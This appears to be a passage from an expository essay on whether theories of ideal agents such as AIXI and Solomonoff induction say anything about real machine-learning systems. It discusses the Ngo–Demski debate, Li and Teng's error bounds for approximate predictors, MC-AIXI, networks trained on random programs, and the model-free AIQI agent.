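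The main practical obstacle is that people are too slow for long trials. Legg and Veness ran most of their agents on 10,000 sampled programs, with up to 100,000 cycles in each. At four seconds per move, the pace Insa-Cabrera and colleagues assumed, one person would need about 111 hours for a single trial of 100,000 cycles. The experiment would therefore have to use short trials whenever people took part, and MC-AIXI lost its lead in short trials. Researchers would have to decide beforehand how much time a fair test of intelligence allows, since neither the equation nor the ordinary meaning of "intelligence" specifies a time limit.

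## Whether the perfect case tells us about real systems

The theorems about AIXI concern an agent with unlimited computing power, but every agent researchers have tested had limited computing power. Physicists also reason from cases that never occur, such as a frictionless surface, and this works because a surface with a little friction behaves almost the same way. It is much less clear whether a very powerful program would behave almost like AIXI. AI safety researchers have argued about this since 2018, and some recent theorems and experiments are relevant to the question.

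### Momentum and fitness

In 2018 the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked whether intelligence is more like momentum or evolutionary fitness. Momentum obeys exact laws, and we can prove things about it. Fitness is essential to biology, but no biologist can write a simple equation for it in terms of an organism's more basic traits. It depends on the whole organism and its surroundings, so a trait like thick fur can help in the Arctic and hurt in the desert.

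Ngo called the view that intelligence resembles momentum "realism about rationality". He was sceptical of it, because human intelligence is messy and so are the neural networks that come closest to it. AIXI did not change his mind, because he thought a brute-force method like AIXI was no more a simple and powerful theory of intelligence than physics is of biology.

Some of those who replied thought he had underrated the mathematics of evolution. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning agents, pointed out that fitness is just the expected number of descendants, which is usually precise enough. Another participant mentioned the Price equation. In its simplest form, where offspring inherit a trait exactly, it gives the change in the trait's average over one generation:

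$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}$$

Here $z$ is the trait, $w$ is an individual's number of offspring, and a bar marks an average. Suppose half the birds in a population have 10 mm beaks and leave three offspring each, and the other half have 8 mm beaks and leave one. The covariance is 1 and the average number of offspring is 2, so the average beak length rises by 0.5 mm, from 9 to 9.5. The equation is exact, but we have to count the offspring before we can use it, and it doesn't explain why longer beaks help.

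Ngo replied that one can define intelligence in a similar way, as expected performance on a broad range of tasks, but he had been asking for a model of how intelligence works. His reply applies directly to the Legg-Hutter score. The score is an exact function of the rewards an agent collects, but it takes those rewards as given, just as Price's equation takes the number of offspring as given.

### How the disagreement moved

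Abram Demski, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defended the search for a theory of intelligent agents but not realism about rationality. He thought rationality was more like fitness than momentum, but argued that biologists still had good reason to want a theory of evolution, because it explains why so many different animals resemble one another. If a comparable theory of intelligent agents exists, people who want to make AI safe should look for it.

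In response, Ngo said he had confused understanding how something functions with understanding its nature. For example, people worked out how voltage, current and resistance are related before they knew that a current is a flow of electrons. He now allowed that a theory of the nature of intelligence might exist, but he doubted that studying perfect intelligence was the way to find it. Einstein had learned a great deal by thinking about the limit of increasing speed, but Ngo was unsure whether imagining organisms that live arbitrarily long and have arbitrarily many children would have helped anyone discover evolution. He thought that "perfect fitness" makes no sense even once we have the theory of evolution, and that "perfect intelligence" may be just as ill-defined.

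Leike and Hutter's results on reference machines give this suspicion some support. AIXI is the best agent relative to a reference machine, much as an organism is fit relative to a habitat, and any computable policy scores close to the maximum on some machine. But unlike a perfectly fit organism, AIXI is exactly defined once someone chooses the machine.

Demski partly agreed about the limit and said his own recent work had been moving away from perfect rationality. But he objected when Ngo put logical induction in the same category as AIXI. An ideal Bayesian knows every logical consequence of its beliefs at once, including the trillionth digit of π. A logical inductor, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described in 2016, starts out uncertain about such facts. It gives each mathematical statement a probability, which it revises as it has more time to compute. Imaginary traders, each a reasonably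 fast program, can buy and sell bets at prices equal to these probabilities. The inductor must set the prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. If it kept giving a probability of 1/2 to "this digit is a 7" for digits it had not yet worked out, a trader could make money by betting against it every time. So if no fast program can find a pattern in the digits, the probability has to settle near 1/10.

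Logical induction is computable, but it takes enormous computing power. Demski valued it because it describes how a limited reasoner should improve instead of describing a perfect one. He contrasted it with AIXI*tl*, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, which limits the length and running time of the programs it considers. He thought this was the wrong way to make AIXI more realistic, because it forced an incomputable idea into a computable form. Ngo still doubted that one should start from the ideal and work down to limited reasoners at all.

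Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, first said that evolution had little effect on practical life. After others objected, he explained that he had meant the study of what makes particular organisms fit, and he accepted that the mathematics of natural selection had probably been very influential. He then stopped asking whether rationality was "real" and asked whether a theory of it could be precise enough for people to build further layers on top.

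Software is Shah's main example of such layers. A Python programmer who adds two numbers doesn't have to think about the machine code underneath, because that code almost never gives a wrong answer. People can build a search engine on many layers like this. An imprecise theory supports only conclusions close to it, such as that overusing antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria. If each layer of a theory were right 90% of the time, independently of the others, a conclusion that needed ten layers would hold only about 35% of the time. Shah thought that a theory of ideal agents was too many steps away from a working AI system, with all of machine learning in between. Demski agreed that they differed on this point.

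One participant answered that computers work even when some transistors fail, because designers allow for failures, and that rather vague theories of management have made companies more productive. Demski compared AI safety with computer security, where an expert doesn't need an exact model of every attacker. A good security argument rests on a few assumptions, each very likely. Shah replied that those assumptions have to be about the system that somebody actually builds. Kosoy's example of cryptography is probably the best precedent for Demski's side, since designers now learn from abstract theory which guarantees they can expect from a code. But nobody implements AIXI, whereas engineers do implement the protocols that cryptographers prove theorems about.

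The debate also changed the mind of a participant who had expected a simple theory of intelligence. He now argued that algorithms don't get simpler as they get better. The ordinary method of multiplying two $n$-by-$n$ tables of numbers takes about $n^3$ steps. More complicated methods take about $n^{2.8}$, and still more complicated ones about $n^{2.4}$. Kosoy answered that mathematicians could in principle prove either that a best method exists or that the improvements never end, and would understand the problem either way. That is true, but in the second case the theory would describe a limit and not how to build the next method.

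By 2020, Ngo thought the core of the disagreement was how much we can learn from the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence about the AI systems people worry about.

### Solomonoff induction as a standard for machine learning

Sterkenburg discusses a similar question about learning. Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that his theory could serve as a kind of "gold standard" for induction. Philosophers sometimes similarly defend ideals of rationality as standards that people can approach but never meet. A machine could approach Solomonoff's ideal as its designers loosened the limits on the length and running time of the programs it considers.

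One might therefore describe the history of machine learning as progress towards Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg thinks this description is empty. Any computable predictor counts as an approximation for some choice of machine and limits, so the description would have fitted whatever researchers had built. Advocates can partly answer this objection by fixing the reference machine in advance. The description would then be informative if true, because it could have been false.

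Researchers might instead treat the ideal as advice about what to build. Sterkenburg finds this advice very weak because it does not specify which of the infinitely many Solomonoff predictors to approach, or which approximations work better in the short run. Every approximation they can run also loses the guarantee of learning every computable pattern, and Neth's dilemma starts from this loss. The remaining advice is roughly to include as many hypotheses as possible, and Sterkenburg asks whether reaching it required so much mathematics.

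He also discusses a 2025 study of neural networks by Mingard and colleagues. A network whose parameters are set at random is much more likely to compute a simple function than a complicated one. When complexity is measured with a version of the Lempel-Ziv method, which many file-compression programs use, the probability roughly halves with each extra bit, as in Solomonoff's prior. Mingard and colleagues see an interesting similarity to Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg accepts that the finding may be important, but he thinks it identifies one particular assumption built into the networks. Researchers still have to find out which kinds of data suit that assumption, and calling it a stand-in for the universal prior doesn't help them do so.

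### How much a small flaw can cost

Even if no approximation keeps the full guarantee, a good one might keep most of it. Li and Teng (2026) calculate how much in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*. They start from a known result about training. Suppose we sample environments from some prior, generate a sequence from each, and train a model to predict the sequences. A model that reached the lowest possible average penalty would make the same predictions as the Bayesian mixture over those environments. If the prior were universal, the result would be Solomonoff induction.

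Real training stops short of the lowest penalty. Let $\eta$ be the number of bits by which a model's average total penalty exceeds the minimum. For an environment with prior weight $w$, the exact mixture's total squared error over an endless sequence is at most proportional to $\log(1/w)$. Li and Teng prove that the approximate model's total error is at most proportional to

$$\log\frac{1}{w}+\frac{\eta}{w}$$

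The second term can be very large, because $w$ is tiny for complex environments. To show that such errors are possible, Li and Teng choose an environment that always produces the same sequence, and find an opening of that sequence that the mixture gives a very low probability $q$. They then make the predictor guess at random for the next $N$ steps whenever it sees this opening. Averaged over all environments, this adds at most $qN$ bits to the penalty, since the opening hardly ever occurs. In the chosen environment, however, the opening always occurs, and each random guess adds 1/2 to the squared error.

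The table assumes a flaw of $\eta=0.001$ bits, and an opening that is about as improbable as the environment itself.

| Complexity of the environment | Exact mixture's total error, at most | Error that the flaw can cause |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 7 | 0.5 |
| 20 bits | 14 | 524 |
| 30 bits | 21 | about 537,000 |
| 40 bits | 28 | about 550 million |

The error is much smaller if we average over environments with the prior's weights. The 537,000 units of error in the third row occur in an environment with about a billionth of the weight, so they add only 0.0005 to the average. Li and Teng prove that the average excess error is at most proportional to $\eta$. They also prove that if the mix of environments changes after training, but no environment becomes more than $C$ times as common, the average error is at most proportional to $\log C + C\eta$. With $C=1{,}000$ and the same flaw, these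 two terms are about 10 and 1.

These theorems answer part of Ngo's question. On average, a nearly perfect predictor performs almost as well as a perfect one. But the guarantee of good performance in each environment can fail badly with any flaw, however small. People who worry about advanced AI often worry about rare situations, and good average performance offers little reassurance about those. However, the proof shows only that errors can pile up in one rare environment, and training might well spread them more evenly.

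Li and Teng suggest their results help explain why language models do well on benchmarks but fail in unusual cases, and why developers should generate extra training data for tasks that are important but rare. Developers already knew about these failures and made such data, so here the theory explains existing practice. The explanation also doesn't need Solomonoff's prior, since the upper bound and the result about averages hold for any prior.

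### A program built from AIXI's equation

A theory can guide engineers in deciding what to build, or someone can notice afterwards that it fits what they built. A fit noticed afterwards is weak evidence that the theory is informative, since Sterkenburg showed that every computable method fits some version of Solomonoff induction. The connection between Solomonoff induction and large language models is mostly a fit noticed afterwards.

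MC-AIXI, the small working approximation that Legg and Veness tested, is the clearest case of AIXI guiding the design of a real system. In *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), Joel Veness and colleagues replaced the predicting and planning parts of AIXI's equation with methods a computer can run.

For planning, the program samples possible futures instead of examining all of them. It spends more samples on actions that have done well, but occasionally tries those it has sampled less. For prediction, it uses context tree weighting, which predicts the next bit from the most recent ones. A context tree is a rule for how many recent bits matter. For example, a tree may use only the last bit if that bit is a 0, but the last three if it is a 1. The method averages over all context trees up to a maximum depth and gives smaller trees more weight, so it is a true Bayesian mixture with a preference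 for simplicity. Its running time is proportional to the maximum depth.

The games it can learn include a simplified form of poker with three cards, a search for a goal on a 4-by-4 grid, and rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that plays at random, except that after winning with rock it plays rock again. If a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the best strategy is to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock, play paper to beat the repeated rock, and then return to scissors. Scissors breaks even on average against random play, but it loses to rock a third of the time, and each of these losses allows a certain win in the next round. This strategy scores 0.25 per round on average. A player who chooses at random until the opponent happens to win with rock, and only then plays paper, scores 0.1. An agent has to plan ahead to find the better strategy, because scissors has no advantage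 in the current round.

*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), a shorter companion paper, presents this as the first practical agent built from the theory and concludes that AIXI's generality "can be largely preserved". This is fair if generality means that one program can learn several quite different games, but not if it means generality in AIXI's own sense, which covers every computable environment. For instance, with a depth of 96 bits, the program cannot learn a rule that depends on something it saw 100 bits ago that has left no trace since.

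Veness and colleagues used the theory to decide which parts an agent needs and how to combine them. Other researchers had already developed both parts, context tree weighting in the 1990s and the planning method in 2006. MC-AIXI therefore shows that one can design a working agent from the equation, but not that the equation leads to better agents than other starting points do.

### Networks trained on random programs

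In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) used the theory to generate training data for neural networks. They ran random programs on a universal machine, with limits on length and running time, and trained the networks to predict the output. They used Transformers, the type behind today's language models, and LSTMs, an older type that reads a sequence one symbol at a time. They prove that this training would lead to Solomonoff induction if the limits grew without bound, the network could represent the ideal predictor, and training always found it. They call the last two assumptions "unrealistic" and acknowledge that, given them, the conclusion follows "tautologically".

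Their experiments are more informative. One used sequences from random context trees, for which context tree weighting gives the best possible predictions. On 6,000 sequences of 256 symbols, the largest Transformers and LSTMs matched this ideal. Nobody had programmed these networks to average over hypotheses, but training produced the kind of predictions that averaging gives, as the theory implied it would. This is good evidence that a theorem about perfectly trained models can describe real ones, at least for sequences as simple as these.

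Nobody can calculate the ideal predictions for the random programs, so we don't know how close the networks came to them. Grau-Moya and colleagues report that larger networks did better and that large Transformers applied what they had learned to other tasks. This suggests that random programs are useful training data, but other varied data might have been just as useful.

A detail of how Grau-Moya and colleagues generated their training programs supports Sterkenburg's complaint that the ideal gives little guidance. Most random programs do nothing of interest, so the researchers changed the probabilities used to generate them and got 137 times as many interesting ones. As with Sterkenburg's biased coin, the mixture remains universal under almost any such change. Universality therefore gave the researchers no reason to prefer one set of probabilities to another, and they had to judge from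 experience which programs were worth training on.

### A universal agent without a model of the world

AIXI maintains a model of its environment and uses it to plan, but Kim and Lee show that we can't safely infer from this that any extremely capable agent must do the same. Their exploring agent, AIQI, predicts only its reward over the next several cycles, without predicting its observations or simulating a future. Earlier agents with comparable long-run guarantees had all used an explicit model.

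AIQI's guarantee requires the true pattern of its rewards to be among its hypotheses. But these rewards depend on what AIQI will do, which depends on its predictions, so the requirement is self-referential. Kim and Lee can satisfy it with a reflective oracle, which reflective AIXI also uses.

Kim and Lee also compared a practical version that uses context tree weighting with MC-AIXI on the poker, grid and rock-paper-scissors tasks, with eight runs of each. For the same amount of computing time, the new program earned more reward on all three because it doesn't spend time planning. The comparison mainly measured speed. Kim and Lee had reduced MC-AIXI's planning on the grid and ended its runs earlier to keep them manageable, and they note that it can play optimally with far more computing power.

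The program they tested doesn't meet their theorem's conditions. The proof requires a gap between the periods over which AIQI totals its rewards, but they left the gap out because they regarded it as only a device for the proof. The program's hypotheses are also limited to context trees. So the theorem led to a design that worked in three small games, but it doesn't explain why the design worked.

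Most of the idea behind AIQI is older than the theorem. Engineers have trained agents to predict rewards without a model of the environment since the late 1980s, and Kim and Lee describe AIQI as essentially the most primitive method of this kind. Their work is valuable because it extends the theory to cover what engineers were already doing.

AIXI and AIQI can also behave differently when they learn from records of somebody else's actions. Suppose a game of several moves gives a reward of 1 if the player chooses A every time, 0 if the player starts with A and then switches, and 0.2 if the player starts with B. The player in the records often starts with A but keeps choosing it to the end only one time in ten. Starting with A therefore earns an average of 0.1 in the records, less than the 0.2 for starting with B, so AIQI learns to start with B. AIXI can learn that choosing A every time earns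 1, and would then do so itself. Hutter proved that AIXI learns to act optimally from such records whenever any agent can. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI sometimes does not, and its own guarantee covers only what it learns from its own actions. To predict what a real system will learn from such records, we therefore need to know which ideal it resembles, and we can't work that out from a general argument about perfect agents.

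### Finding out whether the limit is informative

Advocates of Solomonoff induction could test it on neural networks. They would fix a reference machine, generate sequences from programs of different lengths, and predict that networks need more data to learn the sequences with longer programs. They should also test how well Lempel-Ziv complexity and the frequency of similar sequences in the training data predict the amount of data needed. If program length predicted best on several reference machines, the universal prior would describe something about real learners that the simpler measures don't, but otherwise Solomonoff's theory would add nothing.

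Grau-Moya and colleagues' method could be used to test whether the theory offers useful advice for building real systems. Researchers could train some networks on data from random programs and others on the same amount of data from simpler sources, such as context trees, then test both groups on tasks chosen by someone else. The theory would be a useful guide if the first group did better and its lead grew as the programs became longer and ran for more steps. If the lead soon stopped growing, that would suggest the benefit came from varied data rather than universality.

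Agents need a different test, because AIXI and AIQI disagree about what to learn from other people's actions. One could train agents of several designs on records like those in the game above and see whether they become more alike as they become more capable. If they did, that would suggest there is something like perfect intelligence to study, whatever the design. If they stayed different, an argument based on AIXI would apply only to systems that plan as AIXI does.

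The worst case that Li and Teng describe is probably the easiest to investigate. For sequences from context trees, researchers can calculate every tree's exact prior weight and the best possible predictions, so they could measure where a trained network's errors lie. If the errors were only slightly larger on rare trees than on common ones, the theorems about perfect predictors would be a fair guide even to unusual situations of this simple kind. If the errors grew roughly in proportion to $1/w$, we could use the theorems to understand a real network's average performance but would learn very little from them about its rare failures.
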